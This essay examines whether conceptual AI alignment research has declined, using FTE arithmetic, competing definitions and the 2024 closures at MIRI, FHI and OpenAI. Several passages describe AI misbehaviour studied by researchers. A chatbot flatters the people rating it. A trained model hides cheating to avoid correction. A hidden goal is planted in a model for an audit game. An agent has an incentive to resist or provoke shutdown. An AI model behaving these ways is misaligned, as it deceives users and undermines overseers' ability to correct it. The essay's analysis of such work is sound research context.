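# Has Conceptual Alignment Research Shrunk, or Has the Field Grown Around It?

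## What is the difference between a shrinking number and a shrinking share?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. The problem exists because developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than programming their behaviour line by line. A system can learn to get the reward without learning what the developers wanted. For instance, if people rate a chatbot's answers, the chatbot may learn to flatter them. This is mostly an annoyance in a chatbot, but researchers worry about much more capable systems, where the same kind of error could be hard to notice and harder to undo.

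Conceptual alignment research tries to clarify or solve alignment problems mainly by argument, definition and proof. One example is self-reference, the question of how to design, or even just model, an agent smart enough to think about itself. Ordinary decision theory treats the agent as if it were outside the world, listing its options and working out what would follow from each. But an AI system runs on a computer inside the world and might be able to predict or rewrite its own program, so its calculations have to include itself. Experiments on current chatbots will not fix this gap in the theory. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a guide for donors, reports that one theory group spent much of its year on this question, and considers it unlikely that anyone without a concern for AI safety would do such work.

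Empirical alignment research learns mainly from experiments on existing models. In March 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic published an "audit game" in which investigators had to uncover a goal it had hidden inside a language model. Non-technical AI safety work covers policy, governance, advocacy and communication, such as negotiating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds. Researchers disagree about exactly which work counts as conceptual, but a decline is calculated the same way whichever definition they use.

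### How language models and policy came to dominate

Theory was prominent early because there was little else to do. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter on the field's history, places the start of formal work in the 2000s, when researchers began to replace speculation about thinking machines with decision theory and Bayesian reasoning (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty and of revising beliefs on evidence). *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history built on a log of 323 events, dates the opening of philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to 2005. It dates to 2013 the shift by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, from public outreach to formal mathematics. That shift began agent foundations, the study of agency, decision-making, self-reference and goals independent of how a system is built.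 According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a discussion site, launched in 2014, and the AI company OpenAI started in 2015 with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In 2016, the landmark paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, and Open Philanthropy, which would become the field's largest donor, entered the field.

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, then changed the daily work of most people in the field. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a machine-learning professor recalls that research rooted in current systems surged from 2020, because models such as GPT-3 had abilities that took specialised skill to bring out. Alignment methods suddenly had commercial value. The professor adds that many of the fundamental, conceptual problems remain unsolved, so the shift was not the result of theorists finishing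 their work. Policy work grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The *Genealogy* records governance grants of $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, and government safety institutes followed, starting with Britain's and America's. Its log for 2024 to mid-2026 lists 82 events other than grants, of which 26 concern governance, 12 concern interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and 12 concern evaluations (tests of what models can do).

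Hardly anyone disputes that conceptual work lost its central place in the field. Several of the best-known organizations doing it have also closed or changed course since 2023. These are separate facts, because a line of research can stop being the core of a field without shrinking. The *Genealogy* treats the two as one when it files agent foundations and early strategy research under "faded" and adds that they "were the field's core, then shrank".

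### Counting researchers and taking shares

The size of a research field is usually measured in full-time equivalents, or FTEs. *Employed in R&D in FTE*, a glossary entry from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, defines FTE as the hours a person or group spends on research in a given period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. One person working full time for the year counts as 1 FTE, and so do two people working half time.

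The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to research statistics, defines headcount separately from full-time equivalents (FTEs). The difference matters when people change what they work on without changing jobs. Suppose ten full-time theorists each start giving half their week to experiments on language models. Ten people still do some conceptual work, but the FTEs have dropped from ten to five, even though nobody has resigned and no organization has closed.

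Now let *C* stand for the number of conceptual FTEs and *T* for all FTEs in the field. The conceptual share is

*s* = *C* / *T*.

An absolute decline is a fall in *C*. A relative decline is a fall in *s*, whatever happens to *C*. To see when the share falls, suppose that over some period *C* grows by a fraction *g* and *T* by a fraction *h* (a negative value means shrinkage). Then

new share / old share = (1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*),

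which is below 1 exactly when *g* is smaller than *h*. The share falls whenever conceptual work grows more slowly than the field, including when it grows quite fast.

Published estimates of technical staff show the field roughly doubling from 300 to 600 FTEs between 2022 and 2025. Suppose 60 of the original 300, or 20%, did conceptual work. The 60 is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows some possible outcomes after the field doubles.

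| Conceptual FTEs at the end | Share of 600 | Absolute decline? | Relative decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 10% | No | Yes |
| 90 | 15% | No | Yes |
| 120 | 20% | No | No |

If *C* stays at 60, the share halves even though nobody has left. If *C* rises to 90, conceptual research has grown by half in three years, but its share has still dropped by a quarter. The share stays the same only if *C* reaches 120.

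A subfield's share can shrink for a long time without anyone inside it noticing, because the subfield itself is still growing. Suppose the number of conceptual researchers grows by 10% a year and the whole field by 20%. After eight years, the number of conceptual researchers has more than doubled, but their share of the field has halved. A funder looking at a pie chart would see theory declining over the same years that a theorist would remember as a boom.

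There is an asymmetry here that helps in reading evidence. When the field as a whole is growing, any fall in *C* must also lower *s*, so proof of an absolute decline proves a relative one too. The inference does not run backwards. A share that has dropped from 20% to 10% is compatible with losing people, keeping them or hiring more, depending on how much *T* grew. (In a shrinking field the two can come apart the other way: if *C* fell from 60 to 50 while *T* fell from 300 to 200, the share would rise to 25%.)

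The *Genealogy* shows the same pattern in real data, with events in place of people. Its compiler groups agent foundations with broad strategy research, forecasting and work on learning human values, and calls the group "foundations and strategy". That group accounts for 67% of the 9 events logged for 2005 to 2013, and 6% of about 82 logged for 2024 to mid-2026. That is about six events in the early period and about five in the late one, so the share fell by more than 90% while the count barely changed. Because the early period lasted nine years and the late one two and a half, the group's number of events per year roughly tripled.

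I put no weight on that tripling, because the compiler warns that event counts reflect how much got recorded, and recent years were recorded in far more detail than earlier ones. Agent foundations looks worse on its own than the group does. Its entries thin out after 2021, and the only one in 2024 records MIRI's turn away from technical research, but papers on the subject kept appearing. Although the log is good evidence that the field's centre moved, it is a rather poor guide to how many people work on theory.

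### Where the comparison starts, and whom it includes

Whether *C* has grown or shrunk can depend on the starting year. If, again with invented numbers, there were 20 conceptual FTEs in 2016, 60 in 2022 and 45 in 2025, conceptual research would have more than doubled since 2016 but shrunk by a quarter since 2022. Two people who start from different years could therefore disagree about whether it has shrunk, even though they agree on every figure.

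An early start date affects the share differently. When a field consists of a few people and nearly all of them do theory, the conceptual share starts close to 100%, and the first experimentalist to join lowers it. A decline in share measured from 2005 or 2013 is therefore close to guaranteed, and it mostly reflects the arrival of other kinds of work. Since the present worry is about closures after 2023, a baseline of 2022 or 2023 fits the question better, with the longer series as context. But if 2022 was a peak, the years after it will look like a collapse even though part of the fall is a return to an ordinary level.

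The choice of *T* matters just as much. In the table's case where conceptual FTEs and technical staff both double, from 60 of 300 to 120 of 600, the conceptual share of technical staff stays at 20%. But if *T* also includes policy and advocacy staff, and their number grows from 100 to 500, the conceptual share goes from 15% (60 of 400) to about 11% (120 of 1,100). The share falls by more than a quarter because *T* now includes a group that grew faster than conceptual research did.

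The right total depends on the question. If the question is how technical research divides its effort between theory and experiment, *T* should exclude policy staff. A donor deciding how to split a budget across everything that might reduce AI risk has reason to include them. Either way, the starting and final shares have to use the same total. Mixing the two totals in this example would show a drop from 20% to 11%, and most of that drop would come from the change in definition.

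Even "technical staff" has no sharp boundary. The professor in *Diary of a Doomer* remarks that, from within machine learning, it gets hard to tell safety research from work on making models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began as alignment research and is now an ordinary step in building commercial chatbots. The *Genealogy*'s keyword search for RLHF and related methods found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The compiler cautions that such searches are noisy and overcount, but the upward trend is hardly in doubt. If *T* includes everyone who works on these methods, the conceptual share becomes tiny, even if the number of theorists hasn't changed.

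### What evidence would settle it

To establish an absolute decline, someone has to count conceptual FTEs at two dates, using the same definition and similar coverage, and find a drop larger than the likely error in the counts. If each count could be off by 15, a fall from 60 to 50 is not a finding. The alternative is to track movement:

*C* at the end = *C* at the start + arrivals − departures.

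Departures here include people who stay with the same employer but switch to another kind of research. Arrivals include people at companies and universities whose job titles don't mention theory. If an institute closes and three of its researchers continue their work elsewhere, they count as three departures and three arrivals, so the total doesn't change.

News about the field tends to supply one side of this sum. If 30 of the 60 conceptual researchers left and another 30 arrived, *C* would not move, yet a list of the departures would read like an obituary. Closures are evidence of an absolute decline only together with a serious search for where people went and who else started. (Whether the newcomers can do what the leavers did is a fair question, but a headcount cannot answer it.)

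Changes in coverage can also look like changes in the field. Directories of AI safety groups generally get more complete as their compilers learn of more groups, which raises later counts. A rise in conceptual FTEs between an early, patchy directory and a later, thorough one is therefore weak evidence of growth, but a fall would be strong evidence of decline, since better coverage would have raised the count.

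A relative decline is easier to establish than an absolute one, partly because a share can be accurate even when the counts are too low. If a survey misses a third of all researchers, it might count 40 conceptual FTEs among 200 when there are really 60 among 300, but the share is 20% either way. This holds only if the survey misses every kind of researcher at the same rate, and independent theorists may be easier to miss than engineers at a large laboratory because they appear on no organisation's staff page.

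Showing a relative decline also doesn't require an exact value of *C*. If the field doubled, it is enough to show that conceptual work did not. To deny the relative decline in the example, someone would have to find 60 additional full-time conceptual researchers. A claim of absolute decline requires evidence that new conceptual researchers, wherever they work and whatever their employers call them, did not make up for the people who left.

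## Which work counts as conceptual alignment research?

Alignment researchers have argued for years over whom to count as a conceptual researcher. Adam Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, divided the field in two. He described conceptual research as including "deconfusion", which means making a muddled idea clear enough to reason with, and the search for solutions to the problems this uncovers. His examples include work on deception and on power-seeking (the worry that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and influence). Applied research tests such ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as deep learning, to alignment questions. Shimi thought alignment needed both and that neither was the "real" alignment research.

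Shimi wrote that he started thinking about the split because he was frustrated by always having to defend conceptual research. He then used it to clear up an earlier argument about publishing. He had proposed a journal or conference for alignment, and another researcher objected that machine-learning conferences were accepting more safety papers every year. The researcher conceded that work like "Logical Inductors" (on assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements) and "AI safety via debate" was still very hard to publish. Both examples are conceptual, so the rise in acceptances applied only to the other half of the field.

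Shimi also wrote that applied research had by then "completely dwarfed" conceptual research in people, publications and prestige, seven years after MIRI had been nearly the whole field. He gave no counts, but if his impression was roughly right, most of the drop in conceptual work's share came before the closures that people now worry about.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that he couldn't tell where MIRI belonged. In 2017 it had started software experiments to look for new foundations for optimisation outside ordinary machine learning. He would normally have called work so far from current AI systems conceptual, but it involved running code to test ideas. Bensinger suggested using two scales, one running from today's kind of AI to novel kinds, the other from working on whiteboards to writing code. Shimi answered that his division applies to research rather than researchers, so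 the experiments were applied and the thinking around them was conceptual.

Shimi's answer is the right one for a count in FTEs, because it allows part of a person's week to count as conceptual and part not to. But Bensinger still had a point, because mathematicians studying idealised agents and mathematicians studying neural networks both work at a whiteboard, and a single "conceptual" category would hide a decline in one group if the other grew.

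Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, wondered whether "conceptual" just meant talking openly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Shimi agreed that the work seemed to cluster that way, but he thought the difference in methods mattered too. Sorting by method also works better over time. Shimi listed deception as a conceptual topic in 2021, but researchers now also study it by training models to misbehave and examining the results. A count by topic would classify all of those experimenters as conceptual researchers.

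### Three senses of "conceptual"

The narrow sense covers only agent foundations, so work must be about how agents reason or pursue goals, and it can't depend on the AI being a neural network. This includes decision theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about, and logical uncertainty, the subject of "Logical Inductors". According to Bensinger, MIRI came to these topics when its researchers tried to sketch how to align a very capable AI and immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals (what would happen if the agent did something it won't in fact do). He argued that people confused about such basics are badly placed to find good approaches, even though he didn't expect the eventual solution to look like decision theory. He compared them to someone trying to design a chess program while unsure whether a computer could play chess.

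Theory-led alignment research, the middle sense, adds formal work on particular kinds of system or training. Work qualifies if its main contribution is a definition, a theorem or a conjecture that someone could in principle prove or refute. Experiments can check the mathematics, but they can't be the main result. Several agendas at Sequent, a theory organisation that launched in June 2026, belong here. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, lists learning theory, heuristic arguments and game theory among Sequent's interests. But Clark also lists "personas", and Sequent describes its field as alignment theory "and associated empirics", so it would be a mistake to count everyone there as a theorist.

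Broad conceptual work also includes informal reasoning about threats, plans and safety arguments, wherever people do it. The main contribution has to depend on argument for its support. One agenda is threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a system could cause harm. Another is comparing alignment plans.

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of neural networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) argues that a model penalised for bad behaviour in training may learn to avoid the penalty and not the behaviour. If developers retrain the model whenever they detect cheating, it has a reason to stop them from detecting it. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. This is conceptual work in the broad sense, although it contains no theorem and the percentage is a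 personal judgement.

People who ignore the difference between the narrow and middle senses can misunderstand each other. In an online discussion in June 2026, one commenter said theoretical alignment was in a slump because it was hard to see how it fitted with large language models. Christiano replied that ARC's work was theoretical and fitted well enough, because ARC would apply its methods to language models. Both could be right if the commenter meant agent foundations.

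### The June 2026 dispute over who works on alignment

That discussion took place under *PSA*, a short post from 12 June 2026 in which Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) said that almost nobody was working on alignment. By alignment they meant making sure that superintelligent AIs share human values or follow human instructions. The only people they listed as doing this were ARC, "probably" Sequent, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. They classed most other safety work as indirect, including capability tests, policy and "control" (keeping an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned). They also said that this wasn't necessarily a mistake, and that neither of them worked on alignment.

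Nguyen and Barnett later softened the title to say that almost nobody is *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment. In the edited *PSA*, they call the original title "unnecessarily provocative" and explain that they had been talking to someone who assumed a large part of the safety community did this work. The edited list adds Google DeepMind's agent foundations work and some of its work on debate. They say they aren't very confident about where to draw the line.

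In a long reply, someone, apparently Christiano, called the post a significant overstatement. He counted people who work on supervising models on tasks that humans struggle to judge, on how training generalises, on interpretability and on red teaming (attacking a model to find its failures). He estimated that "probably a few hundred people" in total were doing "direct alignment work". He thought that excluding incremental work merely because it might not scale indefinitely would stretch the definition.

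The two sides largely agree about what researchers do, but disagree about whether work on today's models counts as work on superintelligence. This is a different question from whether the work is conceptual. Most of the "few hundred" are presumably empirical researchers, since the reply mostly names experimental areas. Nguyen and Barnett's indirect category, meanwhile, includes some conceptual work, since some people work on "understanding misalignment" purely by argument. Neither "almost nobody" nor "a few hundred" can therefore be used as a count of conceptual researchers.

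An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, made the same complaint. It argued that RLHF works pretty well for current models but probably won't scale, because people can't reliably supervise superhuman ones. Its test is also whether a method scales, which would include an experimenter with a scalable method and exclude a theorist who proved something about weak systems.

Another commenter asked why Nguyen and Barnett counted ARC but nobody who builds on existing interpretability methods, since the commenter saw ARC's work as an ambitious, speculative kind of interpretability. The commenter complained that any contact with frontier models seemed to disqualify a person. Someone else guessed that Nguyen and Barnett excluded such work because what works on current models may reveal little about superintelligence, and because the easiest progress today depends on the models being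 weak. A third person found it odd to include debate, arguing that debate produces rewards for training and that good rewards alone don't guarantee an aligned model.

As an objection to the list, the complaint about ARC is fair. In *Returning to ARC* Christiano himself says that the most ambitious interpretability research is "quite similar" to ARC's agenda and that people should judge it the same way. Sorting by method gives a less arbitrary answer. ARC's main output is mathematics about explanations, so it is theory-led. A team that pursues the same goal mainly by probing trained models is empirical, whatever its ambitions. (This doesn't make the team's work any less useful.)

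The comments also show how easily a list made from memory leaves people out. One commenter asked why MIRI was missing, and a member of CORAL, a theory group, wrote that CORAL worked on alignment too. The post was quick and informal and left room for additions, but a headcount made this way would have missed both groups.

### Five hard cases

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that this would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The theory borrows from computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, a manageable number of steps) can reach correct answers to every problem in a class called PSPACE. Most experts believe this class contains problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. The proof passes half of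 the narrow test because it doesn't assume that the debaters are neural networks, but it fails the other half because it concerns a procedure for supervision rather than the nature of agents. Debate theory counts as theory-led, while trials in which language models debate in front of human judges count as empirical. Debate may well be unable to solve alignment on its own, but that doesn't affect how the theory is classified.

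Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics about models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, such as neural networks. Some standard approximations fail for these models, and the theory provides replacements. This work is theory-led but falls outside agent foundations because its subject is learning in a particular class of models. Researchers also measure the theory's quantities in trained networks, and that work is empirical. A researcher who spends three days a week on proofs and two on measurements counts as 0.6 of a conceptual FTE.

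ARC works on heuristic explanations of neural networks. Christiano gives the example of feeding randomly generated maths problems to the language model GPT-5.6. Researchers can measure its success rate by running it many times, but they can't predict the rate by analysing how the network works. ARC wants methods that make such predictions by deduction. It conjectures that, as computing power increases, these estimates improve faster than the best empirical ones. In the longer term, ARC plans to use the explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then to train against any bad behaviour they predict.

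ARC has also launched a contest to improve its estimation algorithms on random multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. The contest involves programming, but the aim is to help answer a mathematical question, so the work is still theory-led. It isn't agent foundations, because the conjecture is about computations in general, which need not have goals.

Formal work on shutdown asks how to design an agent that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. Suppose an agent expects value *a* if it keeps running and value *b* if someone presses the off button, and the chance of a press is *p*. Its expected value is

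(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*.

Raising *p* by a small amount *d* changes this by *d*(*b* − *a*), so the agent gains by preventing the press if *a* is larger than *b* and by provoking one if *b* is larger. The incentive disappears only when the two are equal, and it is hard to keep them equal in every situation while keeping the agent useful. This argument is about goals and doesn't depend on how the agent is built, so it belongs to agent foundations and therefore to all three senses. By contrast, training a language model to accept shutdown and checking whether it does is an experiment.

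The last example is a safety case written inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use, with evidence for each step. Working out the argument, for instance by asking which failures the tests would miss, is broad conceptual work. Running the tests is empirical work, and filling in an existing template for a new model is hardly research. A safety case would be theory-led only if its argument rested mainly on a formal result.

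| Work | Agent foundations (narrow) | Theory-led (middle) | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of debate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singular learning theory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heuristic explanations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Formal work on shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argument of a company safety case | No | Rarely | Yes |

The safety case is also the hardest of the five to count, because companies don't have to publish the reasoning behind their decisions. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, uses only public information. Its compilers say they tried to include work that is early or hard for outsiders to understand, but mostly failed. A broad count that relies on such surveys will miss many people whose work on safety cases is in private documents.

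### How the definition changes the answer

Existing headcounts don't establish which work counts as conceptual. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, for example, groups conceptual research with machine-learning work as "technical" research. Calculating the share of researchers in its total who do conceptual work would require a separate count of them.

Whether conceptual alignment research appears to have declined can depend on the sense of the term. As an invented example, suppose that between 2022 and 2026 agent foundations falls from 25 FTEs to 15, other theory-led work grows from 20 to 40, and informal conceptual work falls from 55 to 35. Over the same period, the technical field doubles from 300 to 600.

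| Sense | 2022 FTEs | 2026 FTEs | Absolute decline? | Share of technical field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 25 | 15 | Yes | 8% to 2.5% |
| Theory-led | 45 | 55 | No | 15% to 9% |
| Broad | 100 | 90 | Yes | 33% to 15% |

Whether conceptual research has shrunk depends on which row one picks. Its share of the field fell in every row, because no row doubled as the field did.

Changes of topic can have the same effect. If five agent foundations researchers take up learning theory, the narrow count falls by five and the other two don't change. If five learning theorists start writing threat models, the theory-led count falls and the broad count doesn't change. The narrow count is also the most sensitive to a single closure. In this example, permanently losing five people would cut agent foundations by 20% but broad conceptual work by only 5%.

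It is best to report all three counts, using the same tests at both dates, and to show the layers separately so that growth in one doesn't hide losses in another. Which count matters most depends on the reader's concern. The narrow count suits someone who thinks alignment requires a better understanding of agency and who won't be much reassured by a rise in learning theory. The theory-led count suits someone who wants formal methods that apply to neural networks. The broad count is best for estimating how many people are thinking through whether the plans make sense, but it needs the widest error bars because so much of that work happens inside companies.

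## Which theory programmes closed or changed course after 2023?

At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, the best-known group doing conceptual research in the narrow sense. The University of Oxford had shut the Future of Humanity Institute in April, and OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team in May. Of the three groups, only MIRI's team consisted mainly of conceptual alignment researchers.

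### MIRI turns away from alignment research

MIRI had been cutting back its research for more than three years by then. In 2017 it had moved its main effort to the engineering-heavy work that Bensinger found hard to classify, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this work had largely failed. In an update from the end of 2024, MIRI says it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and to shift to communications and governance in 2023. In between, it looked for better plans and continued agent foundations research on a smaller scale.

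It is unknown how many researchers MIRI lost in this first contraction. In a late 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI says its team was largest in 2020, and its yearly spending fell by about 30% between then and 2022. An employee who answered questions under the appeal described a research push of 2020 and 2021, presumably part of the same programme, as an "ambitious, many-person project" that produced essentially nothing, but still thought it had been the right bet. Because the programme relied heavily on engineering, some of its staff might not count as conceptual researchers in any of the three senses.

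After the early cuts, MIRI's spending reached its low point in 2022, so a count that starts that year will make MIRI's losses look smaller than one that starts in 2020.

Stewart explained in the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that MIRI changed course mostly because its leaders had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment soon enough, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. This hope emerged after Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in TIME magazine in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and policymakers and the public took such arguments more seriously than MIRI had expected.

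The argument that too little time is left depends on forecasts. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. One researcher expected it to take 52 years. If a fundamental theory of agency needs several decades and AGI is nine years away, even excellent theorists will finish too late, and a halt to AI development could give them the time they need. But someone who expected AGI to take 52 years could agree with MIRI about the pace of the research and still want to fund it.

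By the end of 2024, MIRI had extended its judgement to the whole field, writing that alignment research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. One staff member had dissented from the new direction in a note attached to the strategy MIRI published in January 2024, arguing that MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. In that strategy, MIRI still promised to continue its alignment programmes and expand its research team.

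### The end of the agent foundations team

Five months later, MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but they no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus. They also considered making it an independent group, funded by money raised specifically for it, with MIRI handling its legal and financial affairs, but they decided to separate completely.

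MIRI didn't say how large the team was. Its announcement named only Garrabrant, and its *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) identifies Abram Demski as a former member of the "recently discontinued" programme. So two members are documented, and the team was probably a handful of people.

MIRI's newsletter praised the team's "stellar work", and the employee who answered questions in 2025 called the team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The closure is evidence that MIRI's leaders expected AI to arrive before the theory was ready, but much weaker evidence that the researchers had run out of promising problems.

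Some onlookers were puzzled that an organisation campaigning for a halt would drop research that needs time more than anything else, since a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although the employee was glad the research existed and expected MIRI to sponsor other alignment work. Another observer had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, concluding that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working inside an organisation that wasn't hopeful about them. This was a reasonable argument, but it depended on somebody giving the researchers a new home.

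The closure may also have discouraged people who never worked at MIRI. One critic of MIRI's pessimism has argued that, because MIRI had pioneered the agenda, many people concluded when it gave up that any approach of the kind was doomed. If that's right, the damage includes people who never entered the field, and a list of departures would miss them.

MIRI is now mostly a campaigning organisation. Its June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), covers a daily AI news service, an opinion piece on why the US government should lead a global halt, and six papers by its Technical Governance Team, which studies how a halt could work. In late 2025 MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff. MIRI's budget lists most of its governance work under "research", so anyone who takes that to mean alignment research will overestimate how much it still does.

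In the 2025 appeal, however, MIRI wrote that it continued to support "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". In spring 2026, its *Team* page still listed Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein as research staff. Older MIRI biographies describe Eisenstat's work on logical uncertainty and decision theory, both agent foundations topics. It is unknown whether either researcher had been on the disbanded team, and a staff page can't show how they divide their time. Even so, it would be a mistake to set MIRI's contribution to the narrow count at zero after June 2024.

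### Where MIRI's researchers went

Demski's case is the best documented. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the team's end, and then job and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had no grant yet, so he set up a Patreon page to collect monthly payments from supporters.

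People inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to carry on with roughly what he had been doing, and he did. In his main programme, which he calls "tiling agents", he studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve a property that matters for safety. He treats this as a problem of trust. An agent considering whether to build a more intelligent successor can't check all of the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could work them all out, the successor would hardly be more intelligent. It has to rely on general facts, such as the successor's goals. A tiling result gives conditions under which this reliance is justified. Demski hopes such results would also help people understand when they can justifiably trust an AI.

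Demski changed his working methods more than his research topics. MIRI had kept its research private by default for years, and he was somewhat burned out on secrecy. He thought it slowed research significantly by cutting researchers off from feedback, so he planned to publish more and open some of his research calls to the public.

Demski had secured funding for 2025 and 2026 by January 2026, when he published *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026). In spring 2025 he ran a project with four trainees, two of whom became co-authors of his paper "Understanding Trust". That paper puts self-modifying actions in a separate class and assumes their effects are known and certain. In a follow-up, Demski removes the separate class, so the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is closer to the situation of a real machine, which might damage itself by accident,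 for example by overloading its power supply. He considers the follow-up an incremental improvement.

The mentor page *Abram Demski* at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, a network set up to support former MIRI researchers. His second, more speculative line of work there is to guess what advice for engineers the theory would eventually produce and to look for machine-learning research that could follow from it. Any time he spends running such experiments would count as empirical work, but most of what he describes is still theory.

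Demski counts as both a departure and an arrival, so he doesn't change the net headcount, but an FTE count for 2024 would still show a loss. If the decision and the job search took up half of his first six months (he gives no exact figure), the loss would be a quarter of an FTE, plus any time he lost to fundraising afterwards.

Much less is known about his colleagues. Garrabrant planned to continue independently. AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only small amounts, after which it seemed they would have to apply for grants individually. How many of them succeeded is unknown.

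Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, clearly left conceptual work. He spent seven years at MIRI, where he studied the foundations of rational agency, and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes the genetic engineering of human embryos, eggs or sperm. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, he describes himself as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement". He hopes that smarter people could solve alignment, as he explained on the podcast Doom Debates in *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). He also argues that AGI development must stop. Soares and Yudkowsky similarly believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. It is unknown when Benson-Tilsen left MIRI or whether he was on the team that it ended, so his departure may belong to the earlier contraction.

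Eisenstat has continued to produce theory. Demski writes that most of his hope for the field comes from Eisenstat's "Condensation", a theory of concepts. Demski thinks it might help researchers formally define agency, alignment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) in ways that still apply when an agent changes the concepts it uses to describe the world.

At least one person has moved in the opposite direction. Gretta Duleba managed MIRI's communications after its change of strategy and left around the start of 2026. She began full-time technical alignment research on 1 January, as she announced in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026). She is studying John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts because the world favours them. She says she has done more studying than original thinking so far, so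 counting her as a full-time arrival would be generous. She also said that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research. When someone asked how many full-time equivalents it still had on alignment when she left, she replied that this wasn't for her to answer.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford closed on 16 April 2024. It attributed the closure to administrative trouble with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, and forecasts about AI played no part. As at MIRI, the trouble started years before the closure. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

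The institute worked on alignment alongside ethics, other catastrophic risks and AI governance. AI Watch, an online database about the field, links the institute with two conceptual agendas. Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" is the idea that advanced AI could arrive as a large collection of specialised services, with no single agent pursuing its own goals. Stuart Armstrong's "ambitious value learning" is the problem of getting an AI to learn human values well enough to act on them. This is hard because people's behaviour reflects their mistakes as well as their wishes. For example, an AI that watches somebody lose at chess has to work out that the person was trying to win.

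Drexler's agenda is conceptual work in the broad sense because it rests on informal argument about how AI will develop. Value learning can be theory-led when researchers treat it mathematically. Neither is strictly agent foundations, although value learning comes close. The closure therefore probably had little effect on the narrow count and a larger effect on the broad count.

The number of conceptual researchers lost in 2024 is unknown. Two agendas suggest a few people rather than dozens, but a name listed next to an agenda doesn't prove that the person still worked in Oxford in April 2024. After nearly four years without hiring, the institute had presumably already lost some of its alignment researchers, who should be counted in the years they left. It would be wrong to count the institute's entire peak staff as conceptual researchers lost in 2024.

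### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as MIRI reported in its June newsletter.

The complaint about computing power suggests that the team mainly ran experiments, since argument and proof don't need much of it. In the team's best-known experiment, researchers trained GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model to see whether it would outperform that model. The weaker model stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Justifying that comparison took some conceptual reasoning, but the method makes the experiment empirical alignment research. Other members of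 the team may well have worked on plans and threat models. The number of FTEs they spent on this is unknown, but it was probably a small part of the total.

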